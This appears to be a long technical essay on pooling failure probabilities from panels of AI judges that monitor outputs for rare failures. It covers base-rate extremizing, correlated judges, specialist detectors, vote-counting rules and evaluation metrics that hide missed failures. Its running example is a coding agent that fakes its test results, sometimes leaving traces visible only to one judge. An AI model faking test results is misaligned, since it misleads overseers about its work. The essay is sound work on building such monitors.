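Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, found that the two best-known scoring rules correspond to the two best-known pools, the Brier score to the linear pool and log loss to the log-odds pool.

Under the Brier score, a judge that reports a failure probability of p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the item is a failure and p² if it is sound. The difference, 1 − 2p, measures how much the penalty depends on the outcome. If we average this difference over the judges and solve for the single probability that gives the same value, we get the average probability. Under log loss the difference is −log(p/(1 − p)), so the same procedure gives the log-odds pool.

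The matching pool beats the judges' mean score by the same amount whatever the outcome, and no other pooled probability guarantees a larger improvement. For the transcript that the judges gave failure probabilities of 2%, 3%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the log-odds pool gives 5.2%. Its log loss is 0.15 below the judges' mean whether the transcript is a failure or sound. The linear pool gives 14.2%, and its log loss is 1.15 below the mean if the transcript is a failure but only 0.05 below if it is sound.

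The guarantee is useful to someone who has no idea how likely each outcome is, but a developer with labelled data has some idea. If more than about 9% of transcripts like this one are failures, the linear pool has the lower expected log loss, even though it isn't the pool matched to that score. Matching the pool to the score also doesn't make the output calibrated, because the match doesn't depend on the base rate or on how much evidence the judges share. In the example with two 80% judges, the linear pool is the one matched to the Brier score, but extremizing still improves that score.

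The correspondence has a more practical use in learning how much weight to give each judge. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the matching pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so a search for the best weights cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. For bounded scores, a simple method that adjusts the weights after each labelled item eventually performs nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed weights.

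### Rare failures need a different centre

Suppose 1% of outputs are failures. Two judges each flag 80% of failures and 20% of sound outputs, and their errors are independent given the truth. The odds of a failure start at 1 to 99, and a flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A calibrated judge that flags an output gives it odds of 4 to 99, which is a 3.9% probability of failure. If both judges flag it, the odds become 16 to 99, which is a probability of 13.9%.

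When both judges flag an output, any average of their probabilities is 3.9%. Extremizing around 50% with a = 2 squares the odds of 4 to 99 and gives 0.16%. The second flag should have more than tripled the probability of failure, but the correction lowers it below what it would be with no flags at all.

The mistake is to treat 3.9% as evidence that the output is sound because it is below 50%. It is almost four times the base rate, so it is evidence of failure. Neyman describes a pool that measures each forecast from the prior, the probability before anyone has seen the evidence. For a panel of judges, the prior is the base rate. If L₀ is its log-odds and Lᵢ is judge i's, the pool is

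L₀ + Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ − L₀).

Each term Lᵢ − L₀ is the evidence that one judge contributes. If the judges' evidence is independent given the truth, adding every term to L₀ with a weight of 1 gives exactly the right log-odds. With two judges, this is the same as pushing the log-odds pool away from the base rate with a = 2.

The table shows each method applied to 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are failures. Both judges flag 4,600 outputs, exactly one judge flags 32,000, and neither flags the other 63,400.

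| | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | Estimated failures | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 13.9% | 1.0% | 0.06% | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| Linear pool | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.25% | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| Log-odds pool | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.25% | 658 | 0.044 |
| Log-odds pool, a = 2 around 50% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.0006% | 11 | 0.075 |
| Log-odds pool, a = 2 around 1% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 0.06% | 1,000 | 0.040 |

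With the wrong centre, the panel estimates 11 failures instead of 1,000. Its log loss is worse than the 0.056 it would get by giving every output a 1% probability. The plain log-odds pool also underestimates the total, by about a third, so a company that only wants a monthly count should use the linear pool.

Extremizing from the right centre isn't enough if the pooled estimate is wrong. When the judges disagree, their evidence cancels out, so the true failure rate is the base rate of 1%. The log-odds pool gives 1%, and extremizing doesn't change it. The linear pool gives 2.1%, and extremizing away from the base rate with a = 2 raises that to 4.2%.

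Satopää and Ungar illustrate the same point with a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, extremizing should raise it, but the usual method lowers it because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. They therefore define extremizing as a move away from the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues do the same, and point out that earlier methods either assumed a base rate of one half or left it out. Assuming one half does little harm if events happen about half the time, but it does more harm in a monitor for faked test results, which are much rarer.

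With rare failures, noise and missing information can require corrections in opposite directions. Suppose the best available probability is 4%, but one judge overstates the odds fivefold and another understates them fivefold. They give 17% and 0.8%, which average 9%. Correcting for the noise means moving this average down towards zero, while correcting for missing information means moving it up, away from the 1% base rate. A single factor applied to the average can't do both. The log-odds pool already removes this kind of noise, so the factor only has to correct for missing information.

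When the base rate is used as the centre, the result depends heavily on its value. Suppose the five judges who gave 2%, 3%, 1%, 5% and 60% are calibrated and have independent evidence. If the base rate is 1%, none of them found the transcript less suspicious than usual, and adding up their evidence gives a 98% chance of failure. If the base rate is 5%, three of them found it less suspicious than usual, and the same scores give 6%. A factor of 2 reduces this sensitivity, giving 23% and 5%. A developer who doesn't know whether failures make up 1% or 5% of outputs therefore has a good reason to prefer a small factor.

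### Judges who share evidence

So far the judges' errors have been independent, which justifies the largest push. If the second judge is a copy of the first, the probability of failure after two flags is 3.9%, the same as after one. It is 5.7% in the previous section's intermediate case, where the two judges disagree half as often as independent judges would. Pushing the average by a factor of 2 gives 13.9% in all three cases.

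The error matters if the score triggers an alarm. An engineer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm sets the threshold at 10%. With independent judges, extremizing around the base rate then catches 640 failures and raises 3,960 false alarms, which is worthwhile by the engineer's weighting. With two copies of the same judge, it catches 800 failures but raises 19,800 false alarms, which is far too many.

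The next table gives the right factor for the two-judge panels in the previous section when both judges suspect a failure. The overconfident judges are right 80% of the time but give a probability of 95%.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calibrated judges | 2.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Two overconfident judges | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

For calibrated judges, most of the case for extremizing disappears once shared information halves their disagreement. For overconfident judges, every factor in the table is below 1, so the developer should pull the average towards the base rate. Baron and colleagues also found data sets in which the best factor was below 1, and attributed this to forecasts that were much too extreme at the start. Since researchers have mostly found AI judges to be overconfident, a developer shouldn't extremize their raw scores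 by default.

Lichtendahl and colleagues derived how the right weights fall as calibrated forecasters share more evidence. In their model, each forecaster's probability reflects an underlying "information state", and the states have a correlation of ρ. With k interchangeable forecasters, the weight on each one's state is

1/((k − 1)ρ + 1).

The weights of five independent judges add up to 5. The total drops to 2.8 if the judges have a correlation of 0.2, to 1.7 at 0.5 and to 1.2 at 0.8. These totals apply to the information states rather than directly to log-odds, but they play the same role as the factor a. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however many judges the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.2 the limit is 5, and a panel of 100 judges reaches only 4.8, so it justifies slightly less of a push than five independent judges. The actual correlation between AI judges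 has to be measured.

Shared evidence can even make the right answer less extreme than the average of calibrated forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing and illustrate it with loans. Two experts estimate the chance that the next loan will default, and both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Each then sees the results of two past loans. One sees two defaults and says 75%, and the other sees one default and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%.

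If the two experts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 66.7%, so the average needs to move further from the starting probability of 50%. But if they had one loan in common, they saw only three loans, two of which defaulted. The right answer is then 60%, which is closer to 50% than the average is, even though the experts' statements are the same in both cases.

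An earlier version of *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* used two public data sets, one of mortgage defaults and one of defective used cars. Its best method extremized the average of three statistical models about 80% of the time and anti-extremized it the rest of the time. In the published version, which covers more data sets, the share of anti-extremized cases ranges from 18% to 73%. Anti-extremizing was much more common when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. Judges' scores often split this way when only one judge finds a transcript suspicious.

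Lichtendahl and colleagues also cite a finding by Tetlock and Gardner that extremizing gives little benefit to teams of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, because they already share their information well. Extremizing may also give little benefit to AI judges that exchange arguments before scoring an item.

### Do AI forecasters gain from it?

The best direct evidence from language models comes from forecasting. Alur and colleagues built a system in which several agents, usually based on OpenAI's o3 model, independently search the news and estimate the probability of a future event. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140. Extremizing the log-odds pool with a fixed factor of √3, or about 1.73, lowered the score to 0.1085, a larger improvement than the one from averaging.

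Platt scaling with the same fixed factor did slightly better, at 0.1076. That is also the score of their full system, which includes a supervisor agent that searches for evidence to settle disagreements, so the factor may not account for all of the improvement. Fitting the scaling to other questions from the same benchmark gave 0.1071, but fitting it to a different benchmark gave 0.1104. The best factor for the full system would have been 2.27, but they kept the fixed factor of √3 to avoid overfitting. With √3, the system matched human superforecasters.

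These gains probably come more from correcting the model's caution than from reversing the effects of pooling. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50% when they forecast, which they think is a side effect of training on human feedback. In one case, o3 estimated that a swimming record would almost certainly survive the next month, then lowered its probability from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. An underconfident forecaster needs extremizing even when it works alone, but the judges in the previous section are overconfident.

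The overall scores are also weaker evidence about rare events than they appear. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% changes the Brier score by only 0.000024, so this test could hardly detect a benefit or a harm at the probabilities that a monitor for rare failures usually gives. The fixed version of the method also pushed forecasts away from 50%, and the 1% example shows that this is the wrong centre for such a monitor.

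Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus are more mixed on what a larger pool adds. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a statistical tie. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. Adding forecasters evidently doesn't guarantee that a pool holds more useful evidence, so the number of bots is a poor guide to how far to extremize the pool's average.

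The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that a factor derived from Neyman's theory performed well on Metaculus data, though its author doubted that the theory clearly applied there. For AI judges, it is safer to choose the factor and centre using labelled items from the same task, and to accept a factor below 1 if the labels support it.

### The order stays the same

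Extremizing a pool with one positive factor and one centre is a strictly increasing map, so it can't change which items rank highest. For example, when Lichtendahl and colleagues applied the beta transformation to a weighted average on the mortgage data, its log loss rose from 0.2330 to 0.2359, but its AUC stayed at 0.8229. On the used-car data, the log loss also rose and the AUC stayed at 0.7753.

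Switching from one pool to another can change how transcripts rank. Under the linear pool, the transcript with one score of 60% ties with the earlier one that all five judges scored near 14%. The log-odds pool gives them 5.2% and 14.2% respectively, so the transcript with the single high score now ranks well below the other. Pushing the pooled scores outward afterwards cannot reverse this order, whatever factor or centre is used.

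In the 1% example, suppose the company's reviewers can read 4,600 of the 100,000 outputs, and the company sends them the 4,600 with the highest scores. These are the outputs that both judges flagged, and the reviewers will find 640 failures among them. They will find the same 640 whether the panel extremizes around the base rate, doesn't extremize at all, or extremizes around 50% and estimates that only 11 failures exist.

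## Why can averaging hide a failure that one judge saw?

Averaging can weaken one judge's warning in two ways. It can pull the score towards the middle, which recalibration can repair. It can also rank the failure below harmless items, and no increasing function of the average can reverse that order.

Suppose five judges each estimate the probability that an output is a failure. One judge gives a real failure 90%, and the other four, which found nothing wrong, each give it 5%. All five give 30% to an output that is odd but harmless. The failure averages 22% and the harmless output averages 30%, so a reviewer who starts with the highest average reads the harmless one first. An alarm set at 25% would flag only the harmless output, and lowering it to 20% would flag both.

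The size of the panel matters too, because each extra judge that misses the failure lowers the average. If only two judges gave 5%, the failure would average 33% and rank first, and with three it would average 26% and rank second. In the panel of five, even a score of 100% from the lone judge would raise the average only to 24%.

Ranking the outputs by their average score isn't always a mistake, though. If the judges are calibrated and their evidence is independent given the truth, the odds of failure are about 200 times higher for the output with five scores of 30%, whatever the base rate. In the example, both outputs break the independence assumption. All five judges reacted to the same oddity in the harmless output, so their scores contain little more evidence than one score would. The four judges that gave the failure 5% may have been unable to see what was wrong with it, in which case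 their low scores are very weak evidence that it was harmless.

### Faint signals and hidden ones

A coding agent that fakes its test results might write code that looks slightly too convenient. Any judge could notice this, but none could be sure the results were faked. Or the agent might write clean code but leave a suspicious entry in the execution log, which only a judge with access to the log could find. Similarly, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) note in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that when the areas covered by radar or sonar sensors don't fully overlap, a signal may reach only some of the sensors.

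In a simple model, each of five judges' scores for a sound output is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A faint failure raises all five scores by 1.5, while a hidden failure raises only one judge's score, by 3. The table gives the recall of each method, with thresholds set so that 1% of sound outputs raise a false alarm.

| | One judge that can see the failure | Average of five | Maximum of five |
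|---|---|---|---|
| Faint failure, visible to all five | 20% | 85% | 36% |
| Hidden failure, visible to one | 75% | 16% | 55% |

Averaging is by far the best method for faint failures, because the judges' noise partly cancels while the signal stays the same size. For hidden failures, averaging divides the signal by five but reduces the noise only by a factor of √5. In this model, more than √K of the K judges must be able to see a failure for their average to beat a single judge that can see it. That is at least three judges in a panel of five, or 11 in a panel of 100.

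The maximum does worse than the specialist alone on hidden failures, because the other four judges can still raise false alarms, so the threshold has to be higher. But a developer who uses the specialist alone has to know in advance which judge is the specialist.

### The best way to combine the evidence

The best rule compares how often failures and sound outputs produce the scores that the panel gave. If xᵢ is judge i's score, the ratio P(xᵢ | failure)/P(xᵢ | sound) is its likelihood ratio. When the judges are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of failure by every judge's ratio. In logarithms, with π as the base rate,

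log odds of failure = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ log[P(xᵢ | failure)/P(xᵢ | sound)].

A calibrated judge's term in the sum is its log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate. If all the judges are calibrated, the sum is therefore the same as the pool from the previous section that measures each judge's evidence from the base rate.

Ranking outputs by their likelihood ratio, P(x | failure) / P(x | sound), gives the highest possible recall at any false alarm rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. Flagging every output with a particular set of scores x adds P(x | failure) to recall and P(x | sound) to the false alarm rate. The outputs with the highest ratios should therefore be flagged first, because they add the most recall per unit of false alarm rate.

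Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the version for detectors that only report yes or no. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) writes it out. A flag from a judge adds

log(recall/false alarm rate),

and its silence adds

log((1 − recall)/(1 − false alarm rate)).

Suppose a specialist judge catches 30% of all failures and flags only 0.1% of sound outputs. A flag from this judge multiplies the odds of failure by 300, but the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.70, which is only weak evidence that the output is sound. For a generalist that catches 60% of failures and flags 5% of sound outputs, a flag is much weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by 12, but the absence of a flag is more informative, multiplying them by 0.42. An average with equal weights doesn't account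 for either difference.

With yes-or-no votes, the best rule for independent judges is still a weighted count (*IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types*, 2015). A judge's weight is its flag term minus its silence term, so this specialist's vote should count 1.8 times as much as a generalist's. But the rule is optimal only for the information the votes retain (*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, 2026). If judges flag at 50%, a vote doesn't distinguish a score of 51% from one of 99%.

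### When the judges look for different things

The weight of 1.8 is too low if the specialist catches failures that the generalists can't. Suppose a panel has this specialist and four of these generalists, and only the specialist can detect a third of the failures. The specialist catches 90% of that third, and each generalist catches 87.5% of the rest. Each judge flags failures outside its competence only as often as it flags sound outputs, and the judges are independent within each kind of failure. These rates agree with the overall figures of 30% for the specialist and 60% for each generalist.

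The next table compares three vote patterns when 0.1% of outputs are failures. The middle column comes from the weighted rule, which assumes the judges are independent across all failures.

| Who flags the output | Share of votes | Chance of failure by the weighted rule | True chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist only | 20% | 0.9% | 23% |
| Two generalists | 40% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Three generalists | 60% | 34% | 32% |

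Both the plain vote and the weighted rule rank flags from two generalists above a flag from the specialist alone, although the specialist's flag is about 65 times as likely to mark a failure. The weighted rule makes this mistake because it counts the lack of generalist flags as evidence against a failure that the generalists could not detect. Counting the specialist's vote as 2.5 generalist votes would put all three patterns in the right order.

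In the extreme case, only one judge can see each failure, and it could be any of them. The panel's likelihood ratio is then the average of the judges' individual ratios, each calculated as if that judge were the one who could see the failure. The largest ratio usually dominates this average. In the normal model above, a score of 3 has a ratio of 90 and a score of 1 has a ratio of 0.22, so ranking outputs by their highest score is close to the best rule. If the judges are calibrated, ranking outputs by the sum of the judges' odds gives exactly the right order. The failure that one judge scored at 90% and four scored at 5% has total odds of 9.2, against 2.1 for the harmless output, so it now ranks first. Averaging the probabilities hides this failure because a probability can't exceed 100%, while odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 100%.

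The right formula therefore depends on how the judges' errors are related. Kam, Zhu and Gray extended Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated votes in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992). Their version uses the correlations within every pair and every larger group of detectors. Five judges form 26 such groups, and the correlations can differ between failures and sound outputs, so a developer with ten labelled failures can't estimate them all.

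Even the simpler rule needs each judge's recall and false alarm rate. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that these are not readily available in practice, and estimates them by treating the panel's combined decision as the truth. Whenever a specialist judge correctly flags a failure that the panel as a whole passes, this method counts the flag as a false alarm and lowers that judge's weight.

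False alarm rates matter most in deciding how much to trust a specialist's flag, and they are easier to measure than recall because sound outputs are plentiful. If the specialist's recall were 15% instead of 30%, its flag would still multiply the odds of a failure by 150. If it flagged 2% of sound outputs instead of 0.1%, its flag would multiply the odds by only 15.

### Counting flags

Many panels use a simpler method that flags an output when at least k of the n judges flag it. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) notes that such a rule can be applied without knowing how well each detector performs. When judges give scores instead of votes, the rule compares the kth highest score with the threshold. With five judges, using the maximum score is a one-of-five rule and using the median is a three-of-five rule. Under the median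 rule, a lone judge can raise its score from 5% to 100% without changing the panel's score. This protects the panel from one broken judge but also hides every failure that only one judge can see.

Viswanathan and Varshney explain that a k-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of n detectors flag a case, is optimal when the detectors are identical, independent given the truth and use the same threshold. They also cite a proof that, with a large number of detectors, it is suboptimal to raise an alarm when any one flags a case or only when all do. For unequal judges, considering only k-of-n rules leaves out many possibilities. Five yes-or-no votes allow 7,581 rules under which an extra flag never turns an alarm off, and only five of them are k-of-n rules.

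A low k produces more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 10 failures, and each of five judges independently flags 2% of the sound outputs. The chance that at least one judge flags a sound output is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, so a rule that requires only one flag produces about 960 false alarms. The table compares this rule with stricter ones for two kinds of failure. The third column is for failures that each judge independently catches half the time. The last column is for failures that one judge catches 90% of the time and the others flag no more often than sound outputs.

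| Flag the output when | False alarms | Failures caught out of 10, all judges can see them | Failures caught out of 10, one judge can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags it | 960 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| At least two flag it | 38 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| At least three flag it | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

Requiring a second flag removes 96% of the false alarms. If all the judges can detect the failures, this reduces recall only slightly, and going back to a single flag would catch 1.6 more failures, with about 590 more false alarms for each. If only one judge can detect them, requiring a second flag misses almost all of them. A single flag then catches 8.4 more failures, with about 110 more false alarms for each. Whether the extra failures caught justify the false alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the engineer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad, they don't in either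 case.

Flagging on any alarm produces fewer false alarms when the judges share errors. If they all raised the same false alarms, there would be only 200. A developer can also raise the judges' thresholds, but this lowers each judge's recall. To keep the panel's false alarm rate at 2%, each of five independent judges would have to flag only 0.4% of sound outputs. Taking the maximum also requires scores on a common scale, because if one judge always gives higher probabilities than the others, the maximum is that judge's score.

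Some systems combine the two approaches. *How to spot outliers* (2026) describes a data-quality monitor that takes a weighted average of several detection methods but raises a red alert whenever three or more methods raise one, so that the average can't dilute their agreement. It gives more weight to methods that raise few false alarms, much as the likelihood ratio would. The override doesn't help when only one method can detect a failure, so veto rules, which researchers have also tried on LLM judges, set k lower.

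### Evidence from outlier detection

An outlier detector scores how unusual each item in a dataset is, usually without labels, to find things such as fraudulent payments. An outlier ensemble combines the scores of several detectors, and researchers have for years compared averaging those scores with taking the maximum.

Aggarwal and Sathe (2017) explain in *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles* that averaging detectors' scores affects bias and variance differently from taking the maximum. Variance is error from accidents such as which sample a detector used, and bias is the error that would remain if these accidents averaged out. Zhao and Hryniewicki (2018) report in *DCSO* that averaging lowers variance but may lose the contribution of the best detectors, while taking the maximum is good at finding "well hidden" outliers but gives unstable results.

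Dhouib, Wilms and Boes (2023), in *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests*, constructed an example where the maximum score works better than the average. They used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random in many trees and treats an item as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. They placed 127 ordinary points in a ten-dimensional cube and one outlier just outside it along a single dimension. Most of the 100 trees never made a split that revealed the outlier. Over 100 runs, the average of the trees' scores had an AUC of 0.78, and the maximum had an AUC of 0.98.

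They then tested a family of rules ranging from the average to the maximum on 34 benchmark datasets. Giving slightly more weight to high scores improved the results a little on average, but using the maximum made them considerably worse. Evidently, not all real outliers were as well hidden as the one outside the cube.

Other direct comparisons are close. In *LSCP*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) combined 50 versions of LOF, a detector that compares how crowded an item's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. In *Graph-based Selective Outlier Ensembles*, Sarvari, Domeniconi and Stilo (2018) combined 20 versions, as did Zhao and Hryniewicki. The table counts the datasets on which each rule did better. Precision at the top is the share of real outliers among the highest-ranked items, and the precision–recall area also depends mainly on the top of the ranking.

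| Experiment | Measure | Average better | Maximum better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 datasets | AUC | 9 | 11 |
| Zhao and Hryniewicki, 10 datasets | AUC | 4 | 6 |
| Zhao and Hryniewicki, 10 datasets | Precision at the top | 5 | 5 |
| Sarvari and colleagues, 16 datasets | Precision–recall area | 9 | 6 |

These counts aren't independent, because the ten datasets in the second experiment are also in the first. In the first experiment, the average and the maximum both had a mean AUC of 0.772 over the 20 datasets. A mixed rule, which split the detectors into five groups, took the maximum within each and averaged the five results, did slightly better, at 0.776. Zhao and colleagues also found this rule more stable than the plain maximum. They advise against averaging first and then taking the maximum, because the averaging loses information to "blunting".

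The differences on individual datasets were much larger. On the Letter data, where outliers lie among ordinary items, the maximum had an AUC of 0.843 and the average had 0.793. On the Thyroid data, the average did better, with an AUC of 0.966 against 0.939. Its average precision, another measure that rewards ranking outliers at the top of the list, was 0.40 against 0.29. The choice of detectors matters as well as the data. On the Wilt data, the maximum did much better than the average in Zhao and colleagues' experiment but worse in that of Sarvari and colleagues, who used different settings and a different measure.

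In the largest comparison, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory*, Kandanaarachchi (2021) tested seven rules for combining detectors on 12,433 datasets derived from 119 sources. The average was best for 11.8% of sources, the maximum for 15.1%, and a weighted rule for 28.6%. The weighted rule used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to give more weight to detectors that separated items sharply. With other detector settings, the average and the maximum were each best for 11.3% of sources and the weighted rule for 39.6%. Most of these wins were narrow, since under the first settings the best rule was significantly better than the runner-up for only 13 of the 119 sources.

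One of Kandanaarachchi's examples shows why a high score shouldn't always decide the result. Three of seven detectors scored an ordinary point at 0.98 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored it between 0.48 and 0.74. Taking the maximum therefore gave the point the highest possible score. The fitted weights gave the three high-scoring detectors less influence because they separated items poorly, so the point's combined score was low. In three further simulations, the average beat the maximum by about 2, 4 and 5 percentage points of AUC.

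These results support averaging as a cautious default when nobody knows which detectors to trust. *MSAD* (2025) also calls it more robust and less risky than taking the maximum. Aggarwal, in *Ensemble-Centric Evaluation of Outlier Detection Algorithms*, says an ensemble protects against a detector that fails disastrously on a particular dataset, but can't consistently beat all of its members. Averaging probably looks better in these studies than it would with a diverse panel of AI judges. Most of these ensembles consist of many versions of one algorithm, so much of their disagreement is noise. Judges with different tools or instructions are more likely to disagree because one of them has found something. Outliers also made up 1% to 40% of the items in Zhao and colleagues' datasets, whereas the failures a monitor looks for may be far rarer.

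Removing weak detectors before averaging can help a lot. In one of Sarvari and colleagues' ensembles, averaging all 20 rankings gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.2, and averaging only five of them gave 0.8. They chose the five without labels, by keeping the rankings that agreed most about which items belonged at the top. This works if good detectors find the same outliers and bad ones make different mistakes. But it could remove a specialist from a panel of judges, because a judge that finds failures no other judge can see will also disagree with the others about which items belong at the top.

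## Do the usual scores notice when rare failures are missed?

The usual scores often don't show when a panel misses rare failures. When failures are rare, the Brier score and calibration error depend mostly on how the panel scores sound outputs, so a panel that misses every failure can get better figures than one that finds them. Log loss penalizes misses more heavily, but it can also give a better score to a panel that detects nothing than to one that finds half the failures. A developer has to measure detection directly to learn whether averaging hides failures.

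### Ten failures in 10,000 outputs

Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are failures. A constant panel gives every output a 0.1% probability of failure, which is the base rate. Two other panels both give 90% to the same five failures. The "0.05% panel" gives every other output 0.05%, and the "3% panel" gives every other output 3%.

| | Constant panel | 0.05% panel | 3% panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
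| Log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0044 | 0.0322 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.005% | 2.95% |
| Failures among the five highest scores | 0.005 (by chance) | 5 | 5 |

A missed failure adds at most 1 to the total Brier penalty, so detecting five failures among 10,000 outputs improves the mean by at most 0.0005. A panel that gives each sound output a 3% chance of failure adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to the total for each one. Since almost every output is sound, this worsens the mean by about 0.0009. Even if the panel detects all five failures, its Brier score is therefore worse than that of a panel that gives every output 0% and misses them all.

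The 3% panel does even worse on log loss, with four times the loss of the constant panel. The penalty is partly deserved, because the panel's probabilities add up to 304 failures instead of 10. But a reviewer who reads the five highest-scoring outputs will find five failures whether they use the 0.05% panel or the 3% panel.

The same effect has distorted evaluations of real forecasts. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) tested several prompts on questions about events that mostly didn't happen. The most basic prompt had the best Brier score. The paper attributes this to the other prompts raising the model's average probability, rather than to any loss of forecasting ability.

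Mixing common and rare events in one test set makes skill on the rare ones harder to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others has a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves their Brier score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, and appears clearly better.

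### Why log loss penalizes a confident miss more

If a panel gives a real failure a probability of 5%, the Brier penalty is 0.90 and the log loss is 3.0. At 0.05% the penalties are 0.999 and 7.6, and at one in a million the Brier penalty is almost exactly 1 and the log loss is 13.8. Once the probability is already low, lowering it further hardly changes the Brier score, while each tenfold drop adds 2.3 to the log loss.

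Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared the Brier score and log loss for events with a true probability of 0.1%. The expected Brier score depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of zero beats any forecast above 0.2%. Under log loss, a forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty. They suggest that log loss may suit alarm systems better, because overconfidence in those systems can put lives at risk.

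Clipping can remove this advantage. Li's limit of 0.1%, which prevents infinite losses, would raise the forecasts of a panel that always gives 0% to 0.1%, making it the same as the constant panel above. With failures this rare, the limit has to be much lower than the base rate.

The Brier score penalizes panels that answer only 0% or 100% especially heavily. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that such a system beats one that always predicts the common outcome only if it makes fewer errors than there are rare events. If a panel gives 100% to eight of the 10 failures and to nine sound outputs, and 0% to the rest, it makes 11 errors, so its Brier score is worse than if it had given 0% to everything. If it gave those 17 outputs 47%, the share that are failures, its score would improve from 0.0011 to 0.0006. This penalty for claiming certainty can easily be mistaken for a sign of poor detection.

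These differences can decide which way of combining judges looks best. Suppose each of the 10 failures is detected by only one of five judges, which gives it a 90% probability of being a failure. Each judge also gives 90% to four sound outputs that no other judge flags, and all other scores are 0.1%. Thirty outputs then have one high score each, and a third of them are failures.

| | Median | Average | Maximum |
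|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's score for the 30 suspicious outputs | 0.1% | 18% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |
| Log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0031 | 0.0057 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| Failures caught with an alarm at 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures caught with an alarm at 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The median has a better Brier score and ECE than the maximum, although the median misses every failure and the maximum catches all 10, with 20 false alarms. The maximum does better than the median on log loss. The average does best on both the Brier score and log loss, which is reasonable if the alarm is set at 10%. But if the company sets the alarm at 50%, the average catches no failures, and neither score reflects this.

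### Calibration error says nothing about detection

The constant panel has an ECE of exactly zero. The 0.05% panel has a slightly worse ECE because it gave a 90% probability of failure to five outputs that all failed. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, so a developer who chooses a panel by ECE alone may choose one that discards information about which outputs fail.

The bins used to calculate ECE can hide errors too. With ten bins of equal width, every probability below 10% falls in the same bin. Suppose a panel gives 5% to 200 sound outputs and 0% to the other 9,800, which include all 10 failures. The average probability in the bin is 0.1%, and so is the failure rate, so the ECE is zero even though the panel ruled out every failure and suspected only sound outputs.

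Bins that hold equal numbers of outputs separate low probabilities better but can hide the high ones. If the 0.05% panel's outputs go into ten bins of 1,000, the five it scored at 90% share a bin with 995 others, and that bin's average probability is only 0.5%.

Recalibrating with such bins would do more damage than measuring with them. Ignoring constants, the cube-root rule of Sun and colleagues gives about 22 bins for 10,000 labelled outputs, or roughly 460 outputs per bin. Every output in the top bin would get the same score of about 1%, so a reviewer could no longer tell the five detected failures from the 455 or so other outputs in the bin.

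### Scores as averages over alarm thresholds

Suppose a user raises an alarm whenever the failure probability exceeds a threshold c, and the penalty is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. If the panel is calibrated, c is the best threshold for these penalties. Under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. Any non-negative weights give a proper rule, so a developer can choose the weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the weighted-sum result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and a more general version to Schervish in 1989.

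If the panel gives an output probability p, users with thresholds below p raise an alarm and users with thresholds above p don't. With weights w(c), the penalty is therefore

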